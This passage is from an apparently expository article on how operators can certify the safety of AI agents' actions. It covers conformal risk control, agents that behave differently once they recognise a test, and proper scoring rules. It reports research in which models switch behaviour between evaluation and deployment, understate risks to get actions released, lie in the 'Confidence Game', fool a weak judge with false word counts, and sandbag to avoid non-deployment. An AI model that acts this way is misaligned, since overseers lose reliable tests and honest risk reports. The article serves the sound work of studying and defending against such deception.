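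Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 9 times and the second 8 times, but their failure rates in use were 0.024% and 48.4%. A Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 0.05, computed from the second agent's test runs, would certify a failure rate below 0.015%, less than a three-thousandth of the true rate.

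As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. About 1,500 training examples were enough for the model to choose the right label on every new prompt that kept the announcement's original wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in about two thirds of the cases and chose the deployment label only once.

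The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can install such a switch. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reply to those who expect training to favour simpler models that behave the same everywhere. The reply is weak because the training examples explicitly demonstrated the switch, so the experiment does not test whether a model would develop one without them.

A test can still uncover failures and measure how often they occur under the test conditions. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception. The theorem also gives no probability that any real agent has a hidden second mode of behaviour.

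Santos-Grueiro also asks whether tests can identify what kind of agent is being tested, which is a more ambitious goal than certifying a cut-off. An operator who certifies a cut-off only needs the rate of unsafe releases to be about the same in use as in testing, and two agents with quite different aims can have the same rate. The operator can also avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of actions from real use, because the agent then has no separate test to recognise.

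Like Srivastava, Santos-Grueiro recommends looking inside the model. Two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently, so a record of internal activity could tell the agents apart. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for a guarantee.

### How well an agent must tell tests from use

An agent can treat real cases differently from tests only if something it sees distinguishes them. An operator could therefore try to make tests and real use look alike, using the total variation distance between them to work out how closely they must match.

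Suppose someone shows the agent a test case or a real case with equal probability, and it makes the best possible guess about which it is. It will be right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is now the distance between what the agent sees in tests and what it sees in use. If the harm from an action depends only on what the agent sees and does, the distance between reports and labels can't be larger than this. The bound from earlier then gives:

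| Best possible guess is right | TV | Highest risk allowed by a 1% certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% of the time | 0.01 | 2% |
| 55% of the time | 0.10 | 11% |
| 75% of the time | 0.50 | 51% |

The agent in the worked example belongs in the second row. It never mistakes a test for a real case but recognises only one real case in ten, so it guesses right 55% of the time. An agent that guesses only slightly better than chance can therefore raise the risk to several times the certified level.

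Santos-Grueiro derives a related limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If they reveal I nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), behaviour in tests and in use can differ by at most √(2I) in total variation. To keep this bound to at most one percentage point, I must be no more than 0.00005 nats.

These limits apply to the best guess that anyone could make from what the agent sees. If the operator trains a classifier to tell her test cases from real ones and it does badly, the agent may have found a cue that the classifier missed. Asking the agent is no more reliable, since it could hide what it has noticed.

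### When the agent reacts to the cut-off

A certificate can fail even if the operator calibrates on data from real use. Those data come from an agent that didn't yet know which reports would get its actions released. Once the agent learns the cut-off, it may lower its reports to get below that level.

For the invented reporter from the first section, the operator uses conformal risk control with a budget of 1%. She sets the cut-off at 0.01 and releases 8,000 of 10,000 actions, including 80 unsafe ones. If the agent then starts to report 0.01 for everything, she releases all 10,000, including 200 unsafe ones. The risk is then 2%, twice her budget, although the agent's actions haven't changed.

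If she recalibrates on the new reports, no cut-off will meet the budget, so she will release nothing. The agent may then change its reports again. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that uses a score to decide who gets a loan affects who later defaults. Such a system is at equilibrium when retraining it on the data it produces no longer changes it.

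### Reweighting old data for a known change

If the operator knows exactly how the distribution has changed, she can correct for it by weighting the old records. Suppose an agent used to delete a shared directory in 1 of every 100 cases of some kind, and after an update does so in 3 of every 100. Each such deletion in the old records should then count three times. This weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the action now divided by its probability when the operator collected the data. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced such weights to conformal prediction in 2019, for cases where the frequency of inputs changes but the outcomes for a given input stay the same.

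Reweighting doesn't solve the problem of recognised tests. If a kind of case never occurs in tests, its likelihood ratio is infinite and there are no records to reweight. If the agent takes 0.1% of test cases and 10% of real cases for real, each test case it takes for real gets a weight of 100. In a calibration set of 10,000, about 10 such cases, perhaps three of them harmful, would account for most of the estimated risk. The operator would also need to know which test cases the agent took for real.

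She can also choose weights without knowing the ratios, for example by giving recent cases more weight. For such weights, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the data changes when a calibration case swaps places with the new one. Such weighting helps when behaviour drifts slowly, because recent cases have smaller distances, but not if every calibration case is a recognisable test.

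The likelihood ratios are easiest to obtain when the change is in the agent itself. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from an old version of an agent whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new version that nobody has tried in use. A language model assigns a probability to every output, so the operator can compute how much likelier an action is under the new version than under the old one. She doesn't have to ask the agent what has changed. The method then runs a mixture of the two versions, in which the probability of action a in situation x is proportional to

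min( new(a | x), β × old(a | x) ).

With a small β the agent behaves like the old version, and with a large β like the new one. The operator raises β step by step, reweights the old version's records to estimate the risk at each step, and stops before the estimate, with an allowance for the next action, goes over budget. The risk is then on average at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. With α = 1%, B = 1 and s = 1%, the bound is about 2%, twice the budget.

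Prinster and colleagues tested the method with much looser limits. In choosing training data for a statistical model, the method kept constraint violations within a 20% limit on three datasets. In a second task, designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, over 80% of the proposals were soon invalid without the method. Limiting the invalid share to somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials on invalid proposals. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

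The method needs an acceptable old version, access to both versions' output probabilities and a stable mix of situations. If the calibration records come from tests, the need for a stable mix means the method doesn't resolve the sceptics' objection. The operator can compute what the new version would do in a recorded situation, but she has no outcomes for situations that occur only in real use. If she collected the records while the old version was in real use, the method can control the risk of an update.

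### Preparing for the agent's reaction

An operator who doesn't know how the agent will react can list the possible reactions and calibrate as if each case had shown the most damaging one. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) propose this method in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, first released in 2024. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable before any reaction, the usual guarantee holds for every reaction on the list at once.

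In the rank-rule example with 199 unsafe actions, the tenth-lowest report was 0.04 and the operator released actions with p below 0.04. If she thinks the agent might understate risks by up to half in deployment, she halves all 199 reports. The tenth-lowest is now 0.02, so she lowers the cut-off to 0.02. An unsafe action that the agent would have put at 0.04 in testing is then not released, even if the agent reports 0.02 for it in deployment.

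The list of possible reactions is hard to justify for an agent. A bank can argue that applicants have only a few practical ways to improve their score, but an agent can state any number. If the list includes reporting zero for everything, the lowest possible report for every unsafe action is zero, and the operator releases nothing. If the true reaction isn't on the list, the guarantee weakens by the total variation distance between the true reaction and the closest one listed, averaged over cases. For reactions with no randomness, even a small error in the list can make that distance 1, which leaves no guarantee. Csillag and colleagues also assume that the reaction leaves the outcome unchanged, which is false if the agent starts to propose different actions.

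Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, avoid the list by moving slowly. The operator starts with a cut-off that releases nothing and raises it in steps, collecting new labelled data after each one. She may move from λ_old to λ_new only if

risk at λ_new in the latest data + sampling margin + τ(λ_new − λ_old) ≤ α.

The last term allows for the agent's reaction to the new cut-off. The constant τ must be at least as large as the agent's sensitivity, which is how fast the distribution of losses can change as the cut-off moves. If it is, every cut-off along the way stays within budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

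Li and colleagues simulated loan applicants who lower their predicted risk of default by 0.3 whenever that is enough for automatic approval. They measured a sensitivity of at most 1.38. With a budget of 30% and 2,000 applicants per step, the method kept its guarantee. A budget of 1% would make progress much slower. With τ = 1.4, the operator could then raise the cut-off by at most 0.7 percentage points in the first step, even with unlimited data and no observed harm.

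The sensitivity is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field. That may be reasonable for borrowers, whose habits are on record. But a strategic agent could behave well at every cut-off up to 0.05 and exploit the operator as soon as she goes above 0.05. No finite τ covers such a jump, and the earlier steps would give no warning of it.

### When the reaction is too strong

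Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that strong enough reactions make a useful guarantee at equilibrium impossible. They measure the strength by a number L, defined so that changing the predictor from f to g changes the distribution of the data by at most

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × distance(f, g).

If the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no procedure using a finite number of samples can guarantee predictions that are both valid and informative at equilibrium in every environment with that sensitivity. A prediction here is a set of labels that should contain the true label with probability 1 − α. It is uninformative if it always includes both "safe" and "unsafe".

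The proof uses two environments, in each of which a predictor states a single number for the share of actions that will prove unsafe. The true share is always slightly higher than the stated one in the first environment and slightly lower in the second. Each time the operator retrains the predictor to match the data, the true share shifts again, so the stated share climbs towards 100% in the first environment and sinks towards 0% in the second. If the difference at each step is small compared with 1/n, the operator can't reliably tell from n samples which environment she is in. Yet at equilibrium nearly all actions are unsafe in the first and nearly all are safe in the second, so an informative prediction that is valid in the first is wrong in the second.

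This is a worst-case result. In a particular environment with L above 1, some procedure may still work, but the operator can't tell from L alone whether one will. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but it takes roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without a reaction. That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, the number of samples needed to keep the excess error under two percentage points grew roughly in line with this formula.

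In the bank example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the density of applicants' scores near the cut-off. Stated probabilities cluster on round numbers, so a small move past 0.05 could change the decision on many actions at once. An agent that learns to report just below the cut-off would make the clustering worse.

A similar condition applies to interacting vehicles and robots. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies a vehicle that keeps a certified safety margin from others, which change course in response. The vehicle then needs a new margin, and the others respond again. Two constants measure how strongly the margin depends on the others' behaviour and how strongly their behaviour depends on the margin. If the product of these constants is below 1, repeated recalibration is guaranteed to converge. In simulations with two and three vehicles,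 the method raised the success rate by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

Calibration alone remains possible no matter how strong the reaction is. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2025 result by Juan Carlos Perdomo that predicted probabilities can match observed frequencies across many subgroups with no limit on L. The two results are compatible because a calibrated probability, such as the base-rate reporter's constant 2%, doesn't have to rule anything out.

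When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro advise weakening the reaction by limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions, rather than collecting more data. For instance, an operator could send some actions to review regardless of what the agent reports, so that the agent gains less from a lower report.

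## View four: make the reporter honest first

The fourth view is that developers should make the reporter honest before anyone certifies anything. Reducing what an agent gains by misreporting is a step towards this. An agent that always stated what it believed would report the same way in tests and in use. If it chose riskier commands when nobody was testing it, and knew they were riskier, it would report a higher risk and the cut-off would hold those commands back.

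Honesty here means the agent states its own belief, which can still be wrong. An operator would therefore still need labelled cases to check how good an honest agent's probabilities are.

### Why truth is the best report when only the score counts

A developer can train for honesty with a scoring rule, which calculates a penalty from the reported probability and the outcome. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a rule proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

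The squared-error penalty, or Brier score, is strictly proper. Suppose an agent believes that an action has a chance b of being unsafe, and reports p. Its penalty is (Y − p)², which it expects to be

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²
= b − 2bp + p²
= (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p = b. If the agent believes the risk is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for an honest report and about 0.196 for a report of 1%.

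The term b(1 − b) is zero both when harm is impossible and when it is certain. An agent that cared only about its score would therefore be as willing to propose a surely destructive command as a surely harmless one, provided that it reported the risk correctly. The score rewards good forecasts but not safe actions, so the developer has to encourage safe actions in some other way.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the idea to confidence that a language model states in words. The model answers a question and then gives a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence that the answer is right. Just before it writes that number, it assigns a probability qᵢ to each possible value i. The training loss is the squared error averaged over these values:

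Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of a right answer is η, value i has an expected loss of (η − i/100)² plus a constant. The average is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to η. For η = 0.667, that is 67. The training needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, so nobody has to supply the correct confidence.

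The researchers trained three small open-weight models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and four other question sets.

| Model | Calibration error on HotpotQA, before and after | Average over all five sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 |
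| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 |

Training also improved how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. But the theorem only describes the report that minimises the loss, and a particular training run may not reach it. Qwen's stated confidence was still off by 42 percentage points on the kind of question it had trained on, and its calibration error on school mathematics hardly changed. A proper score by itself therefore gives no finite-sample guarantee. The experiments also concern right answers, not safe actions, and the confidence the model gave did not affect what happened to its answer.

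### When the report decides whether the action goes ahead

When an operator uses a cut-off, the agent's report affects whether its action is released as well as what penalty it expects. Suppose she releases actions with p at or below 0.05, and the agent believes that a deletion has a 20% risk. Reporting 0.05 instead of 0.20 raises its expected penalty by only (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225. If release is worth more to the agent than that, it does better by lying. Training could easily give an agent such a preference, since it rewards finished tasks and a blocked action may leave the task unfinished.

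*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes the same conflict between a mayor and a weather forecaster. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that, added to her gain from the decision, equals a proper score. For an agent, each time the operator releases an action, she would take away exactly what release is worth to the agent, so she would need to know that value. If she knows it only roughly, Boutilier can bound how far the report will stray from the truth, but can't in general ensure that it is honest.

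Lovén and Tarkoma's *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers an operator who can't pay such compensation and controls only the approval rule. It proves that, when perfect sorting is possible, the operator's best approval rule always gives the agent a reason to misreport. She wants to approve every action above some level of quality and none below it. If the chance of approval instead rose linearly with the report, the agent would shift every report by the same amount under the squared-error score, and she could subtract that amount. But this rule would also approve some bad actions and reject some good ones.

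However, the operator can still sort the actions correctly if she expects the distortion. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, she wants to approve tasks with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of squared error. An agent with exactly a 40% chance would be willing to claim up to 70%, because (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. She therefore sets the bar at 70%. Agents with a chance between 40% and 70% all claim 70%, while for agents below 40% the penalty for claiming 70% exceeds the value of approval, so she approves exactly the tasks she wanted. The agents between 40% and 70% report false probabilities, but this doesn't matter if she only wants to sort.

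This works less well when the acceptable risk is small. Suppose the operator wants to release only actions with a risk of at most 5%. The agent's largest penalty for understating a 5% risk is 0.05², or 0.0025, which it incurs by reporting zero. If release is worth more than that to the agent, no bar can separate actions just above 5% from those just below. If release is worth 0.09, the agent gains by reporting zero for any action with a risk below 30%.

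A logarithmic penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is also strictly proper and penalizes false certainty far more. The expected penalty grows without limit as the reported risk approaches zero, so a suitable bar exists however much the agent values release. If the agent values release at 0.09 on this scale, the operator would have to set the bar at about 0.33% to release the actions with true risks of up to 5%.

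To choose the threshold, the operator has to know how much the agent values release relative to its score, and nobody can measure that directly in a language model. Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that the agent is penalized for inaccuracy on every action, including those the operator holds back.

### A blocked action has no outcome to score

If the operator blocks the deletion, she never sees whether it would have destroyed anything. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that a standard proper score no longer guarantees a truthful report when the report selects the action and only the selected action has an outcome. This is true even for an agent that cares only about its score.

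Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and blocked actions carry no penalty. An agent that honestly reports a 3% risk has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. If it reports 50% instead, the action is blocked and it gets no penalty, so it has a reason to overstate every risk. If the operator instead fixes the penalty for blocked actions at 0.25, the agent can have a reason to understate risk. An agent that believes the risk is 20% gets a penalty of 0.25 if it reports truthfully, but has an expected penalty of only about 0.18 if it reports 5% and the action goes ahead.

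A penalty of λ(1 − λ) for blocked actions, here 0.0475, removes both temptations. The agent with the 3% risk still prefers its penalty of 0.029, and the agent with the 20% risk prefers to be blocked. But every report above the cut-off now carries the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to distinguish a 6% risk from a 90% one. The operator would have to release even the worst actions occasionally, so that their outcomes can be scored, to give it a reason. Lovén and Tarkoma cite a result by Yiling Chen and co-authors that only rules of this kind, which give every decision some chance, keep honest reporting strictly best. An operator can hardly run a command that the agent believes will wipe a database just to score the forecast. She could have an expert judge the blocked command instead, but the agent would then be forecasting the expert's verdict rather than the command's outcome.

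### The Confidence Game

Many users have no scoring rule and rely on an agent's reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this situation as a two-round game, then puts a language model in the agent's role.

In each round, a user has a task that is worth 1.00 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay the agent a fee of 0.10 to try. In the version used for the experiments, the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows which kind it has, and sends the user one of two reports, 85% or 15%. The user gains most if she delegates only when the chance of success is above 60%. On average, delegating leaves her with 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, compared with 0.50 if she does the task herself.

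The agent collects its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. It is either honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and maximises its fees over the two rounds. It may also be more or less able, and an able agent gets easy tasks more often. The user starts with a belief about each trait and revises both as she goes. Unless she delegates, she doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded.

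An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the strategic agent is not an equilibrium in either round of their game, except when the report doesn't affect the agent's earnings. In the last round, the agent has no reputation left to protect, so it claims 85% if that will earn the fee.

In the earlier round, suppose the user believes that even strategic agents tell the truth. She then takes every report of 85% to mean that the task is easy, and if the agent fails, she assumes the task was one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, take the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. Her trust can't be justified, because it removes the penalty for lying.

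How often the agent lies depends on its reputation. If the user would trust it even after a failure, it claims 85% on every hard task. If she would stop trusting it after a failure but not after a success, it still claims 85% every time if it cares enough about the present fee. With the numbers above, this means putting more than 46% of the total weight on the first round. A more patient agent lies on only some hard tasks, just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about hiring it again.

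The agent can also gain by understating its chances, because the user can't see a rejected agent fail. But understating helps only if the user considers a low report at least as good a sign as a high one, which she does only if she believes that most agents are dishonest.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the true probability of success for each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than a mistaken estimate. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round. In each situation, they asked for 20 reports on each kind of task, for a total of 4,000 reports.

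The model knew it would probably fail the hard tasks, but it reported an 85% chance of success for 56% of them. It reported easy tasks correctly 98% of the time. In 75 of the 100 situations, it lied about at least half of the hard tasks.

The model lied less than the theory predicts for a perfect strategist. In the 16 situations where the only equilibrium was to claim 85% every time and the first round had the largest weight, it claimed 85% for about 72% of hard tasks. The researchers asked the model what payoff it expected from each report, and when the two payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. But in cases where the user was certain to delegate, it estimated that a high report would win the task only about 68% of the time. So it seems to have lied less because it underestimated the user's trust, not because it was reluctant to lie.

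The instructions told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how a model reports when someone gives it a selfish goal and permission to mislead, not how often it would develop that goal by itself. Changing the wording also changed which features of the game the model responded to, though the model lied often under every version with reported rates.

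In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as a player in the game.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
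| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence, which an operator might repair by recalibrating. The reports also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (second row), which matters more because rescaling can't fix it.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose from the reporting behaviour in the first experiment. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent lied, she could recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the other 71% because the agent now gives the same report for both easy and hard tasks, so she cannot tell them apart. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64% are able, the trusting user would be better off without any agent. Her loss shrinks as the share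 of able agents grows, but she still loses 36% of the possible gains when all of them are able.

The game is about success at a task, not safety. When the agent fails, the user loses her fee and the value of the task, and she learns of it at once. A harmful action can do damage far greater than the value of the agent's work, and may be discovered long after the agent has moved on to other tasks, which makes reputation a weaker restraint. The incentive still applies to safety if an agent values having its actions released. The operator has one advantage over the user in the game if she or the developer can change how the agent is trained.

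### Rewarding honesty apart from the task

One way to use that advantage is to reward the report separately, so that admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models. After the model answers a request, it receives another message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. That reward never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

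On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be 22% if the model did so in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it did so in 50%.

According to OpenAI, almost all of the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about the model's honesty, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a deletion is safe. If the agent doesn't know that a directory holds the only copy of last year's invoices, it can't warn anyone before deleting it or confess afterwards.

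The confession judge has no access to the truth, so the proof for proper scoring rules doesn't apply, and a model could in principle learn to deceive this judge too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it earns more by cheating. When asked to confess, it may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge by denying that it cheated. But it can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check a specific admission. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, the model earns more by confessing.

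OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, and the judge often accepted the false count. The same judge scored the confessions, yet with training the model came to confess in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. The result supports the argument for faults that are easy to point out. It is weaker evidence for faults that would be hard to verify even after an honest confession, such as a subtle flaw in a long program.

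Because the judge needs no labels of what really happened, developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on safety tests. Barak and colleagues see this as a way to keep a model from learning to confess only when a situation looks like a test. That would remove one of the cues that the sceptics of the third view think an agent could use.

A later, somewhat improved round of training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests, but its confessions got worse on a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In that test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and found that the model mostly admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. They call these borderline cases. But the motive is the important part for an operator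 who relies on test results, because it would show that the agent changes its behaviour to influence how people treat it.

A confession also differs from the report p because it comes after the action and states whether the model broke an instruction, not how likely harm is. A developer could train a stated probability on the same principle by letting actions go ahead during training regardless of what the agent reports. The protection would weaken if later training used a cut-off, since the agent would then lose the reward for finishing its task by reporting a high probability of harm.

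### Bounding harm by the most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a separate system estimate the probability of harm by weighing many possible theories of the world. The method relies on one theory being right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide a high risk predicted by the right one. If the operator instead acts on the highest risk that any theory predicts, the true risk can't be higher. To keep one absurd theory from blocking everything, the operator ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible.

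Each theory starts with a prior probability. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of the observation under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. The operator ranks the theories by posterior and chooses a small number w. She keeps a theory if its posterior is at least w times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

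Here is an invented example for the deletion command:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The directory holds only temporary files | 70% | 1% |
| Colleagues sometimes leave notes there | 25% | 2% |
| Another program stores its backups there | 5% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.2%. With w = 0.01 the operator keeps all three theories, and her bound is 40%. With w = 0.1 she drops the third, and the bound falls to 2%. A larger w allows more actions but makes it more likely that she has dropped the true theory.

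Bengio and colleagues prove how small w must be. If the true theory has prior probability P(true), and w is less than δ × P(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action,

true risk of harm ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory she has kept.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, the result about gambling behind the second view's anytime-valid tests. If the data come from the true theory, one divided by that theory's posterior is not expected to rise. So the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. With a prior of 1% and δ = 0.05, the true theory's posterior will, with 95% probability, always stay at or above 0.05%. In that case, any w below 0.0005 keeps the true theory on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is at least the true risk.

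This argument doesn't require the next case to resemble past ones. Each theory predicts the whole sequence of observations, including any changes along the way, so one theory can be that the agent will behave well until the tests stop. The bound also covers a single action given what is known about it. The methods based only on calibration data couldn't usefully do this because they had to work for every possible data source, whereas this method assumes that the true theory is on a list.

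The method also handles sensibly the sceptics' case of two agents that no test can tell apart. If a reassuring theory and a worrying one predict the same test results, those results don't change their relative plausibility. Unless the worrying theory began with a very low prior, the operator keeps it and takes its prediction about real use seriously. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about tampering. As long as the records of harm are correct, no evidence can distinguish a theory about real harm from one about recorded harm, so a cautious system keeps both. It could then avoid a first act of tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

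Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for i.i.d. data that doesn't require choosing w. The bound is the risk predicted by the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted risk. But this version holds only after some unknown number of observations, so it isn't a finite-sample guarantee.

### What the Bayesian bound needs instead

Instead of exchangeability, the bound assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. To choose w, the operator needs to know a lower limit for that prior. If the truth is one of a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, w must be below one in twenty million. If the truth isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't hold. Each theory has to give the probability of everything observed, so it is hard to imagine a list that contains the exact truth about a computer network and its users.

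The operator still needs labels to make the bound useful. Suppose the true risk of a kind of deletion is 1%, the risk under a rival theory is 40%, both theories start out equally plausible, and w = 0.0005. The operator can expect to drop the rival after about 17 labelled deletions. If the risk under the rival theory is 2%, she needs about 2,400. The method can quickly rule out theories that greatly overstate the risk, but it needs many more labels to confirm that the risk is within a strict budget.

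Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards, and if a reward comes out too high, the game ends in an explosion. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible strings, and the system could calculate the probability of each exactly. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

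When w was close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When w was close to 1, it seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a simpler rule that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With 1,024 equally likely strings, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if w is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee if w is above roughly 0.001. The agent could therefore do very little when w was small enough for the 95% guarantee.

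At larger values of w, the bound still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, mainly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the system usually gave too low a figure at these values, so the good overall rate hid errors where they mattered most.

For a real agent, the system couldn't calculate the posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, and repeating the search for the most worrying plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action. They list the network's errors as an open problem, because the agent might learn to find cases where the network underestimates risk. The operator would then again depend on a number from a trained model, which may be wrong in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

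### LawZero's honest predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is trying to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. A team led by Yoshua Bengio set out the mathematical case for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The system should predict honestly without goals of its own, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If the predictor has no preference about what follows from its answers, it has no incentive to understate a risk to get an action released, and the conflict in the Confidence Game doesn't arise.

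The predictor works with a guardrail that measures how much an answer would raise the log odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 3% adds about 1.1 to the log odds, and so does raising it from 0.001% to 0.003%. When harm is rare, the guardrail therefore responds to the proportional increase, whereas a fixed cut-off on p would let the second answer through.

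The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose answers, even with the guardrail, raise the log odds of harm by more than an acceptable amount. Unlike the δ of a calibrated cut-off, this is the chance of bad luck in training, so the operator has to trust assumptions about how the predictor was trained.

The training is meant to reward probabilities that fit together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a directory holds shared results. Deleting it carries a 25% risk if it does and a 0.5% risk if it doesn't. The overall risk must then be

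0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 2.95%.

If a predictor gave 1% when asked directly, whether it passed a 2% cut-off would depend on how the operator asked the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that the loss LawZero proposes is lowest only for the true Bayesian posterior and penalises such inconsistencies. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way, and earlier work cited in the paper found that they break even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Consistency alone wouldn't make the 2.95% right, because the numbers used to calculate it could all be wrong.

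Until recently, the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that it only predicts, while customers want agents. According to interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same predictor can drive a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. They also warn that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because other AI systems are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match.

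## How much models know about the safety of their own actions

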